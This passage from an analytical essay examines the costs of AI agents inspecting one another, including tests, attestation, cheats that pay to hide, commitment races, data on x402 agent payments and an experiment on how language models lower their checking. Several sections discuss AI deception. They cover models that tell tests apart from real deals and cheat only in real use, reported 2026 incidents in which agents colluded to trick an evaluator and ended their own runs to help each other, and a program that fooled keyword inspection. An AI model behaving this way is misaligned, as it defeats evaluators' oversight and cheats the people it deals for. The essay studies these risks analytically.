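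The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, the plain payoff maximisers took over the whole population in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive players. These results compare three sets of instructions and don't show whether a charge for reading would change which one wins.

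### Testing a neural network

In these experiments, the language model wrote a short program and the program made the moves. Inspection is much harder when the language model itself decides what to do. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and reading them does not prove what the model will do. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, notes that an inspector can formally verify a simple rule-based bot, but that current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

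Inspectors therefore rely on tests. An inspector needs about 3/p tests with no cheating to be 95% confident that a model cheats in no more than a fraction p of situations. For a limit of 1%, that is about 300 tests, which cost $4.50 at 1.5 cents each.

Higher stakes call for more tests. Suppose an inspector accepts an average loss of $10 per deal from cheating:

| Loss from one cheat | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
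|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable cheating rate | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Tests needed | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost of testing | $4.50 | $450 | $4,500 |

Testing costs 0.45% of the possible loss in every column, so raising the stakes does not reduce the ratio. With random stopping, the cost grew only with the square root of the stakes. An inspector who accepted a larger average loss when the stakes were higher would need fewer tests.

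These numbers depend on the tests resembling real deals and on the model behaving the same way in both. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can cheat undetected in any situation the tests don't cover, as long as it can tell that situation apart from the tests.

### Confirming which model ran

Testing a model is useful to an inspector only if the same model makes the deal. Xia and colleagues describe three ways to confirm this, which differ in how much trust they require, how much computation they add and how ready they are for use.

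- **Hardware attestation:** a protected part of a chip runs the model and signs a statement of what it ran. This adds relatively little computing, but the inspector has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.
- **Cryptographic proof:** the operator produces a mathematical proof that a particular model computed a particular output. The inspector doesn't need to trust the hardware, but the proof has to account for the model's whole computation, which makes it expensive to produce.
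- **Optimistic verification:** everyone accepts the result unless somebody challenges it within a set period and proves that it was wrong. This adds little computing when nobody objects, but the parties have to wait.

A cryptographic proof can easily cost more than reading or testing. If producing a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the answer it covers, it would add roughly $15 to the cost of a 1.5-cent answer and $15,000 to the cost of a $15 task.

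None of the three methods shows how the model will behave. A company can prove which model it is running even if that model cheats. The check also has to cover the model's instructions, because the same model can be honest under one set of instructions and deceptive under another, as the players in the Coin Game were.

However, combining these methods with testing makes it safer to reuse stored results, because the inspector can confirm that the model and its instructions haven't changed. If a $4,500 set of tests covers a model that then makes a million deals, testing costs less than half a cent per deal, plus the cost of each confirmation.

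## When one decision is worth a great deal

A company that makes a million small deals can spread the price of one inspection over all of them. A single $10 million deal has to bear the whole price, but it can also bear a much higher one. The argument for ignoring inspection costs in such cases runs as follows:

- An inspection costs about the same however much money depends on it.
- Computing keeps getting cheaper, so that price falls over time.
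- More capable agents make fewer mistakes when they inspect one another.
- So the cost-to-stakes ratio approaches zero as stakes and capabilities rise, and an agent with a lot to lose will always inspect.

### Who holds this view

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, comes closest, although he writes about coordination in general rather than inspection alone. In *trade or merge?*, an email to a discussion list, Dai (2008) compared AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they must bargain, enforce contracts and accept that some good deals fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could build a third AI to act for both.

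Dai (2019) returned to the idea in a forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He thought AIs would likely coordinate "at lower cost and greater scale" than people can, for example by combining their utility functions (the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes). If so, he argued, AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and people could not count on those laws for protection. An AI designed so that it could not merge with others in this way would also be at a disadvantage.

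Two sides that merge still need to inspect, but they inspect their joint successor instead of each other. Before handing over its resources, each side has to confirm that the new AI will pursue the combined goals.

In the forum question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), a sceptic compared AIs reading each other's code to people cooperating by looking at each other's MRI scans, which nobody can interpret well enough for that. The sceptic argued that running a copy of the other AI would not be easy either, because an AI would have the same trouble as a person keeping the copy safely contained.

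Adele Lopez answered that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the gains from coordinating and find a way around such obstacles. Dai added that AIs could negotiate and build a successor together even if they had no explicit utility functions. Another reader was not confident that AIs of roughly human ability would coordinate, but expected vastly superhuman ones to be better at both containment and transparency. These answers assume that inspection gets easier as agents become more capable, but a more capable counterpart is also better at hiding things.

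### A $10,000 inspection of a $10 million deal

If the argument's premises are true, the cost of inspection is indeed trivial under the earlier formulas. Suppose the amounts in the trust game are 100 times larger, so that Alice hands over $10 million, an honest assistant earns $2.5 million for each side, and a dishonest one takes $15 million. Suppose also that an inspection costs $10,000 and is always right.

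If Bobble cheats with a fixed probability, Alice should inspect whenever that probability is between 0.1% and 99.6%. Below that range she does better to trust Bobble without inspecting, and above it she does better to refuse the deal.

If Bobble chooses how often to cheat, it cheats in 0.1% of deals. Alice still inspects five times in six, so a theft succeeds about once in 6,000 deals. Alice earns $2,487,500 on average, which is only 0.5% less than she would earn from a company she could trust completely. If cheaper computing cut the price to $100, she would lose $125. (At either price she may still refuse to deal at all, because the equilibrium in which she walks out never disappears.)

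The same is true of a population. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, Garrabrant's mixture would contain one CooperateBot in every 1,250 agents, and once FairBots made up 0.4% of the population, they could spread among DefectBots.

### Inspections that need people

Cheaper computing lowers only the part of the price that pays for computing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time and experience limit how cheaply anyone can verify the result. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chat and images, produced output that a person can check in seconds. For longer tasks with higher stakes, they expect verification to become the scarce resource.

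This objection is weak for a single $10 million deal. A specialist who charges $250 an hour costs $10,000 for a 40-hour week, the price the example already assumed. The objection matters more if thousands of such deals need the same few specialists. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of specialists to shrink because AI is taking over the junior work that teaches people to verify.

Catalini and colleagues also warn against replacing the specialist with another AI, since AIs can share blind spots and give false confidence. This is a more serious problem for Alice. As in the smaller trust game, an inspection that catches fewer than five cheats in six can't keep Bobble honest. If every inspector she can hire misses the same tricks, hiring more won't raise the catch rate. Their argument is theoretical, though, and experiments are needed to measure how often AI inspectors fail together.

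### Cheats that pay to hide

The weakest premise is that inspection has a fixed cost, because an agent with more to gain from cheating can justify more effort to hide it. A simple model illustrates the effect, but it is a thought experiment, and no measurements support its main assumption, a constant ratio between two costs.

Suppose that a cheat can spend money on looking honest. Cheating a cooperator earns T and honesty earns R, so hiding is profitable as long as it costs less than T − R. Suppose also that uncovering a trick costs k times as much as hiding it did. To catch every cheat that could make a profit, the inspector has to be ready to spend k(T − R). Cooperation is worth R − P to the inspector, so the cost-to-stakes ratio is

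k(T − R) / (R − P)

Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 changes nothing, because the inspection also costs 100 times as much. In the table, the $100,000 deal is the original trust game and the $10 million deal is the larger version.

| k | Inspection for a $100,000 deal | Inspection for a $10 million deal | Share of the client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125,000 | $12.5 million | 500% |
| 0.2 | $25,000 | $2.5 million | 100% |
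| 0.01 | $1,250 | $125,000 | 5% |
| 0.0008 | $100 | $10,000 | 0.4% |

If uncovering a trick costs a fifth as much as hiding it, the inspection costs Alice everything she gains from the deal. A $10,000 inspection is enough only if uncovering a trick costs 1/1,250 as much as hiding it.

The size of the temptation matters here, not the size of the deal. In the earlier example, an honest deal earned $10 and cheating earned $10.50, so the ratio is 0.05k. Inspection is then worthwhile even if uncovering a trick costs ten times as much as hiding it.

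Honest deals bear most of the cost of inspection, because an inspector can stop after finding a trick but spends the whole budget when there is none to find. Cheaper computing doesn't help much, because it also lets a cheat buy more hiding with the same gain from cheating, T − R.

The model overstates the cost of inspection in some respects. A cheat that expects inspectors to catch it some of the time won't spend the full T − R. There may also be a limit to how well a cheat can hide a trick by spending more, especially in a short program, and beyond that limit the cost of inspection would stop rising. But a cheat that can use one trick on many clients can afford to spend more than T − R on it, unless the clients share what they find.

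The value of k also doesn't have to be constant. In Fortnow and Santhanam's factoring game, Alice can send a longer number with very little extra effort, but this makes factoring it much harder for Bob. If hiding something in a program works like that, k rises with the stakes.

Some evidence suggests that hiding defection can take little effort in small programs. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld described a tournament from around 2014 between programs that read each other's code. Many of them looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winner included the right words and defected anyway.

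*A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a more sophisticated example. The inspector finds every place where the opponent simulates it, replaces the result with "cooperate", and checks whether the edited program could still defect. The edit fails if the opponent's code has one extra line that gives the inspector's program a second name.

### When no inspection is good enough

Hiding can also be undetectable from what the inspector sees. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues covers this case for programs that see only part of each other. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for one that sends the other side the same signal but makes any move the player likes. If both players have them, only the outcomes of the ordinary game can be stable without randomising.

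Suppose two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One player replaces its program with a lookalike that defects. The other program receives the same signal as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched gets T instead of R. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect remain in equilibrium whatever signals they receive.

This proof doesn't depend on the price of inspection. The result is the same whether the signal is free or costs $10 million, as long as some defecting program could send it too. In a one-sided deal such as Alice's, the result holds if only Bobble has undetectable deviations, because Alice's decision then can't depend on whether Bobble's assistant steals.

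Tests have this weakness whenever an agent can tell them from real deals. Duclaux and colleagues connect the problem to *evaluation awareness*, AI models' ability to recognise that someone is testing them. They also cite reports on the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. Those reports show that agents can treat a test as something to beat, but not how often a model behaves well in tests and then cheats in a real deal.

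High stakes make this problem worse. An assistant that stole only sums of $1 million or more would pass every test with smaller sums. Alice can't risk a real $10 million in each test, so she would have to fake a $10 million account well enough to convince the assistant. A more capable assistant would require a more convincing fake.

Full source code avoids the theorem, because a player can't change its program without changing what the other side sees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, undetectable deviations require every signal to come from both a program that cooperates and one that defects, whereas with full code each signal comes from exactly one program. But the programs in the model can use whatever they see, while a person with all the weights of a language model may learn little from them, which is the sceptic's point about MRI scans.

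### Agents that want to be inspected

A dishonest company has reason to hide its cheat, but an honest one loses money when inspection is too expensive, because Bobble earns nothing if Alice refuses the deal. An honest Bobble would therefore pay up to $2.5 million to make its assistant easy to check. A dishonest company could not do the same without exposing its cheat.

Bobble could publish the code. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide on its donations and shows everyone the source code. An operator can also choose to reveal nothing, but Oesterheld expected some to publish because publishing makes cooperation possible.

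Bobble could also write the code so that little can be hidden in it. *A failed solution* notes that the trick with a second name fails if the rules forbid programs to rename, copy or reassign their opponent. Filan once took part in a tournament that capped the length of programs and disqualified any that ran too long. Such rules restrict honest authors too, but they lower k.

Bobble could even prove that the assistant can send the money only to Alice's own account. Suppose the proof costs Bobble $200,000 to produce and Alice $100 to check. The total is 20 times the price of the original inspection but only 8% of Bobble's profit from one deal, and Bobble can show the same proof to its next client. The cost of the proof depends on the program, not on the amount of money it handles, so it again shrinks relative to the stakes as they rise. Voluntary openness can therefore keep inspection costs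 negligible for large deals, although the inspected party now pays most of them.

This works only for programs simple enough to prove things about. Oesterheld questioned how many real programs are that simple. Filan replied that he treats the mathematics as a model of cases where agents have good reasons, but not strict proof, for their beliefs about each other. Neither was sure that the results apply to those cases.

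A short program can hold Alice's money and block transfers elsewhere, but choosing good investments may take a language model with billions of weights. Bobble could let the model choose investments and have the short program enforce the limits. The proof would then rule out simple theft, but the model could still deliberately choose a bad investment that benefits Bobble.

Insurance is another way around the problem. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to insure what their AI agents do. Bobble could deposit $10 million that Alice would receive if her money disappeared, and she would then have little need to inspect the assistant. But Bobble would need to have $10 million to spare, and somebody would have to decide whether a theft took place.

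### What an inspection gives away

Revealing its code can hurt even an honest agent. Oesterheld said that firms that trade stocks by computer don't want competitors to learn how their programs work, because competitors mostly gain at their expense. The startup in Kovařík and colleagues' example fails for a similar reason, because a partner who can simulate the founder learns the password.

The amount an agent gives away by being inspected often rises with the stakes. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to $12 million for a company that its owner would sell for $9 million. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might agree on $10.5 million. A seller who has read the agent's code can demand $12 million. Letting the seller inspect then costs the buyer $1.5 million, 150 times the price of a $10,000 inspection. In a deal twice the size, it would cost the buyer $3 million.

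In some markets only one side needs to reveal how it makes decisions. Oesterheld mentioned auctions, in which the seller announces the rule for choosing the winner and the bidders can keep their methods secret. But if the buyer's agent has to show that it will pay and the seller's agent has to show that it will deliver, both sides need to reveal something.

The two sides could hire an inspector to read both programs and report only whether each will keep its word. This keeps their price limits secret, but it makes the inspector worth bribing. A side that could gain an extra $12.5 million by cheating could pay far more for a false report than the inspector's $10,000 fee. To deter this, the inspector must stand to lose more by lying, through a damaged reputation or a penalty, than the bribe is worth, and that loss must grow with the size of the deals.

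### The cost of looking first

Inspection also takes time. If a deal loses 0.1% of its value for each day of delay, a ten-day inspection reduces the value of a $10 million deal by about $100,000, ten times the price of the inspection itself. The same delay would take the same fraction of any deal's value, as in Fortnow and Santhanam's discounting.

An agent can also lose by learning too early what its counterpart will do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other sees it and has to swerve. Kokotajlo argues that agents that choose purely by consequences are in this position whenever they bargain, because they give in to any commitment they learn about before making their own.

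In this sense, an agent is second if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. An agent that inspects the other before committing therefore makes itself second.

For example, agents A and B are dividing $10 million, and A has committed to demanding $7 million. If B reads that commitment before making its own, B must choose between $3 million and nothing, so it takes the $3 million. If B had committed to $7 million without looking, and A had read that before committing, B would have received $7 million, so looking first cost B $4 million. But if both commit to $7 million without looking, both get nothing.

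This problem arises when there are several ways to cooperate and the two sides prefer different ones. Most large deals between companies are like this, since the companies have to settle the price as well as whether each side will deliver. The problem doesn't arise between two FairBots, because a FairBot offers only one kind of cooperation and reading it costs the reader only c.

Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and said he was not certain the problem is big. The argument would also not apply to an agent that refuses bad offers regardless of what it has read. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent should not simulate its counterpart until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal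 might keep a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

If agents did follow that rule, they would give up inspection in the bargaining stage of a deal, however cheap it was.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Kokotajlo worries most about commitments that an agent can't take back. A person can rarely bind themselves for life, but an AI system might do so by changing its own code. He imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anybody who bullies them. Both count a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but one defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, two standard rules for dividing a gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

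The rules can produce very different splits. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 million and agent B can't use more than $5 million. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains and gives each agent $5 million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have received, so agent A gets $6.67 million and B gets $3.33 million. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they demand $11.67 million in total. Each believes that its own demand is fair and that the other is a bully. A $10,000 inspection would have revealed the conflict, but only if it had come before both commitments.

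Ordinary errors are also harder to recover from when there is only one large decision. If an inspection wrongly clears one cheat in every 1,000 deals, the average loss on a $10 million transfer is $10,000, the same as the inspection's price. A firm that makes thousands of such transfers can treat this as a running cost. Someone who makes only one either loses nothing or loses all $10 million, and may reasonably pay much more than $10,000 for a better inspection.

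Alice could reduce the risk by sending her money in ten instalments of $1 million and checking the results after each. A dishonest assistant could then steal about a tenth as much before she stopped paying. Not every large decision can be split up like this. Two AIs that merged in the way Dai describes would have to give their successor control of their resources at some point, and if the inspection had missed something, neither would have the means to take them back.

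## When agents make many small transactions

An agent that buys data or computing one request at a time can't lose much from any single mistake, unlike an agent deciding on a $10 million deal. But an inspection that costs a few cents may cost more than the thing the agent is buying. Whether this matters in practice depends on how small the payments are and what else protects the buyer.

### How large the payments are

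Most of the data on payments by AI agents comes from *x402*, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. A program requests something from a website, such as a price feed, and the site replies with its charge. The program sends back a signed permission to pay, and an intermediary called a *facilitator* records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402 in May 2025. Nearly all the payments are in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar.

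Visa, the card network, studied these payments with the data firm Artemis in a 2026 report. By 21 April 2026, x402 had handled about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, or about 14 cents each, excluding the fake and test payments Artemis could identify. Yet Visa's web page about the report describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent". It describes payments on a newer protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), the same way, though they averaged 22 cents ($25,000 over 115,000 transactions).

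The two figures for x402 are compatible if the web page gives a typical payment rather than the mean. If 99 payments are half a cent each and one is $13.50, the mean is 14 cents, but almost every payment is a fraction of a cent. The median payment of $0.007 behind *Agentic Commerce Bench* fits this explanation. Visa does not state which average it used, so this is only the most likely reading.

Other counts cover different periods and blockchains, and treat suspicious payments differently. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts x402 payments over 280 days on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) has a much smaller count for Base, from a shorter list of facilitators. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-data company TRM Labs, covers three blockchains. Two news reports have more recent figures. CryptoSlate's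 *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* uses Artemis data for May 2026, and Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) covers the week of 17 August.

| | Payments | Total value | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| Ling and colleagues, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
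| Hodge, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | $0.05 |
| CryptoSlate, May 2026 | 2.9 million | $1.2 million | $0.41 |
| Cryptopolitan, one week in August 2026 | 8.7 million | $0.37 million | $0.04 |

(CryptoSlate gives a mean of $0.52 for May, which doesn't match its own totals.) The August week had more transfers than any earlier week in 2026, but the average transfer had fallen to 4 cents, from about 50 cents in the record week of November 2025.

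Although most payments are tiny, most of the money moves in larger ones. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports an analysis of x402 on Base by Chainalysis, another blockchain-data company. Payments of $1 or more carried 95% of the value, up from 49% in early 2025, though that date is odd because x402 launched in May. The share carried by payments between 10 cents and $1 fell from 46% to 4%, leaving about 1% for smaller payments.

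### How much of this is agents dealing with each other

Much of the early x402 traffic was speculation. In late 2025, people used x402 to buy a new token called PING, which for a time raised weekly transactions by more than 10,000%. Hodge found that speculation made up most of the identifiable commerce in that period, and that a single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026. Payments for AI services became prominent again only in mid-2026.

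Some of the traffic isn't commerce. Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it went, checking whether it ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of accounts. They couldn't rely on the usual signs of fake trading, such as identical amounts sent at regular intervals, because a real agent buying the same data every minute would look the same.

In 21% of payments, the money provably went back to the payer, either directly or through a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked accounts. These payments could be fake or the internal bookkeeping of a company that runs wallets for its customers. Only 15% went to somebody with no visible link to the payer.

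The provably circular payments carried 54% of the value. They averaged about 82 cents, while all the others averaged about 19 cents, so circular payments account for much of the apparent size of x402 payments. Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine payments on Base total between $188,000, the amount shown to have reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million.

Hodge instead removed payments to oneself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which eliminated about half of the $52.7 million. He then estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the rest came from AI agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since the launch. The lower figure includes only payers that made small, varied payments for months and had either registered as an agent or bought from more than one seller. Hodge admits that these criteria may miss agents that buy a single service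 at a fixed price. He estimates that agents moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

The share also depends on what counts as an agent. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, counts software as an agent if it can start a transaction on somebody's behalf, so even a simple script with access to a wallet may qualify. Hodge's tests would exclude most such scripts.

The kind of counterparty matters more for inspection costs. The typical x402 seller is a website with a posted price, which is paid first and has no reason to inspect the buyer. These transactions are therefore more like the one between Alice and Bobble, where only one side has to trust the other, than a meeting of two FairBots. None of the counts measures how often two agents each decide whether to keep their word. The counts also leave out the larger purchases that agents make for people with ordinary payment cards.

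### The smallest payment worth an inspection

Suppose a buyer prepays an amount v for a service worth 1.5v to her. If the seller is honest, she gains 0.5v, and if it takes the money and delivers nothing, she loses v. She deals with each seller once, and her only protection is to inspect the seller before she pays.

This is the trust game with a gain of 0.5v and a loss of v, where v is the payment. By the earlier formula, an inspection is worthwhile only if it costs no more than the gain times the loss divided by their sum. Here that is 0.5v² / 1.5v, or a third of the payment. The short check by a language model costs 1.5 cents, so it is worthwhile only for payments of at least 4.5 cents. The long check costs 45 cents and needs a payment of at least $1.35.

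Above those sizes, the seller cheats at a rate of c/v and the buyer loses a fraction 3c/v of what she would gain from an honest seller.

| Payment | Cheating rate, short check | Buyer's gain lost | Cheating rate, long check | Buyer's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.007 | not worth inspecting | all | not worth inspecting | all |
| $0.30 | 5% | 15% | not worth inspecting | all |
| $10 | 0.15% | 0.45% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
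| $1,000 | 0.0015% | 0.0045% | 0.045% | 0.135% |

In the cells marked "not worth inspecting", the buyer expects the seller to cheat and refuses the deal. At Visa's mean of 14 cents, the short check is barely useful. The seller would cheat 11% of the time and the buyer would lose a third of her gain. The August mean of 4 cents is slightly below the limit, and the median of $0.007 is far below it.

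Many services charge a tenth of a cent per request. Inspecting such a seller would be worthwhile only if it cost less than a thirtieth of a cent. That may be enough for a short script to run a test, but not for a language model to read much code at the prices assumed here. Cheaper models would lower the minimum transaction size worth inspecting in proportion. If the short check cost a tenth as much, it would be worthwhile for transactions of half a cent or more.

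Asking a person to approve each payment is no better. CryptoSlate estimates that an approval in a digital wallet takes 5 to 15 seconds, which costs 3 to 10 cents if the person's time is worth $25 an hour. By the same one-third rule, the payment would have to be at least 10 to 31 cents, and the person would only have glanced at it. Approving every x402 payment in May 2026 at that speed would have taken between 4,000 and 12,000 hours.

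Payment companies are therefore building ways for a person to approve many payments at once. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed instructions that can set a price ceiling and a time window. With a $5 ceiling, dishonest sellers can take at most $5 from the buyer, but the ceiling doesn't help the buyer identify them.

The calculation also assumes that every payment is a separate deal. A buyer that expects to make 1,000 one-cent requests to the same seller can treat them as one $10 purchase, and a single short check then costs 0.15% of the total. MPP already groups payments in a similar way to save on blockchain fees. It uses one transaction to open a session and one to settle it, however many payments the session includes. But a seller can behave well at the start of a session and badly later, so the buyer has to keep open the possibility of checking again.

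### Spot checks and deposits

A buyer can make cheating unprofitable without checking every transaction. Suppose the buyer checks a random share s of transactions. Compared with dealing honestly, a seller that cheats earns t more if nobody notices, but ends up d worse off if the buyer catches the cheating, because the seller forfeits a deposit or loses future trade.

Cheating then gains the seller (1 − s)t on average and loses it sd. The loss is at least as large as the gain when s is at least

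t / (t + d)

In the trust game, t was $125,000 and d was only the $25,000 honest profit, so Alice's checking rate was five in six. A deposit makes d much larger than t, so very few checks are enough.

For example, suppose a service charges one cent per request and costs the seller half a cent to provide. A seller that sends back made-up answers saves the half cent, so t is $0.005. If the seller loses a $5 deposit when caught, the buyer needs to check about one request in 1,000. At 1.5 cents per check, that adds 0.0015 cents to each request, or 0.15% of the price. Even the 45-cent check would add only 4.5%. Without the deposit, neither check is worthwhile for a one-cent payment.

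The buyer still has to carry out the checks, but as in the trust game, it would save money by quietly stopping once every seller was honest, and cheating would then become profitable again. A marketplace could solve the problem by promising a fixed rate of checks and doing them itself, since its reputation depends on keeping the promise.

The buyer could also receive the deposit. A check that catches a cheater would then return the one-cent payment plus $5, so checking is worth 1.5 cents if at least 0.3% of sellers cheat. Cheating would settle at about that rate. But buyers would also gain by accusing honest sellers, so somebody has to judge the accusations.

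Fast sellers can also cheat many times before the first check finishes. A seller that answers 100,000 requests during an hour-long check can save $500 by cheating on all of them before it loses a $5 deposit. The deposit has to exceed what the seller could gain by cheating before the first result comes in.

The threat of losing future trade can replace the deposit, at least for small payments. Ling and colleagues found that 624 sellers in Coinbase's directory of x402 services had received at least one payment on Base. Their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. If half of that is profit, a seller whose customers all leave loses about $2. This is enough to deter cheating on one-cent requests if buyers check one in 400. For $10 jobs on which the seller could save $5 by cheating, buyers would have to check five in seven.

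Even the $2 is at risk only if buyers tell one another about the cheating and the seller can't return under another name. New wallet addresses are easy to create, and a new seller can fake a good history. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in blockchain fees. At that rate, faking 10,000 past payments would cost $26, and the facilitators pay the fees. A deposit is harder to fake than a reputation, because the seller has to have the money.

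### Checks that depend on the size of the payment

Some proposed payment systems match the check to the payment. *TessPay* has three tiers:

- **Under $10:** the system checks that the user authorised the purchase and keeps a simple receipt from the service. It settles many small charges together and accepts some risk of disputes in return for speed.
- **$10 to $1,000:** the system holds the buyer's money until it has a cryptographic record of the agent's web requests and the replies, which shows that the agent did the work it claims to have done.
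- **Over $1,000:** one such record isn't enough. Several independent witnesses have to confirm it, or secure hardware has to vouch for the agent, and the system may add a waiting period in which somebody can object.

By the one-third rule, a buyer with no other protection would want the middle tier's check on a $10 payment if it cost up to $3.33. *TessPay* doesn't give the actual cost. If it is closer to 1.5 cents, buyers would gain from using the check on payments much smaller than $10, though they would also have to wait seconds or minutes for it.

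Sellers have an incentive to keep each payment below a tier boundary. If a $5,000 job were split into 501 payments of just under $10, each payment would get the lightest check unless the system added up payments to the same seller. *TessPay* mentions both the volume and the value of transactions when it assigns a tier, but doesn't explain how it would combine them.

The evidence in *TessPay* also concerns what the agent did, and an agent can complete every required step and still produce a poor answer. The paper leaves answer quality to future work.

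*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides transactions by what the buyer puts at risk before anyone can check the result. If she risks only the fee, as when buying a slide deck, a third party holds the fee until the work passes an evaluation. If the agent needs control of her money first, as a trading agent does, an insurer prices the risk, may require a deposit from the agent's operator, and pays her if the agent fails in a way the contract covers. A trading agent that charges $50 can put $100,000 at risk, so choosing a check based only on the fee would make it far too weak.

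Holding the fee doesn't remove the inspection cost, because somebody still has to decide whether the work is acceptable. For a one-cent request, that decision could cost more than the request itself.

Neither scheme has a record of use that would show whether it works. *TessPay* reports no live transactions, and Hua and colleagues published their standard as open-source software and tested it in a simulated market. With x402 itself, the buyer pays before getting the service, and no payment is held back.

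### Whether language models learn to check less

People usually stop checking a supplier that has proved reliable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether language models do the same when each check costs them something.

Four agents play a series of escape-room games. They escape if one of them volunteers the correct four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own part. For the other parts, it can see which agents vouch for an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it itself, or volunteer a password.

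A correct password frees everybody still alive, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins, and its score is the number it has left if it escapes, or zero if it doesn't.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, was a script whose reliability Chen controlled. Nobody told the models when D was wrong, so they had to work it out from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death.

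Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the total number of checks by the three copies in each game. The column for one early failure includes only the games after D's mistake.

| | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Reduction | Checks after one early failure | Score, D always right | Score, D wrong in first three games |
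|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 | 3.80 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 | 3.79 | 2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 | 3.39 | 2.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 | 3.44 | 2.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when D was always right. The two smaller models cut them much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. Chen treats GPT-5.4 mini's reduction as statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix. The models gave D's record as their reason for checking less.

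One mistake in the first game made most of the models more careful for the rest of the series. GPT-5.1 and Opus still checked less than their versions without memory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it would check a stranger. Sonnet's total didn't change. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus went from 1.33 to 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87.

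The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% at D, up from 3%. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

Two mistakes in a row affected the agents much more than two mistakes far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after mistakes in games 1 and 2, but only 24% after mistakes in games 1 and 5. An agent that only counted mistakes would have treated the two cases alike, and one that gave more weight to recent mistakes would have been more suspicious of D after mistakes in games 1 and 5.

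In all six of Chen's scenarios, GPT-5.1 had the highest score and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking everybody, had the lowest. The cost of the checks explains only part of Flash's result. When D was always right, Flash's agents spent about 1.9 of their four coins each and would have kept 2.1 if they had always escaped. They averaged 0.86 because many died. Across the scenarios with mistakes, 44% survived, and 99% of the deaths happened because nobody had volunteered.

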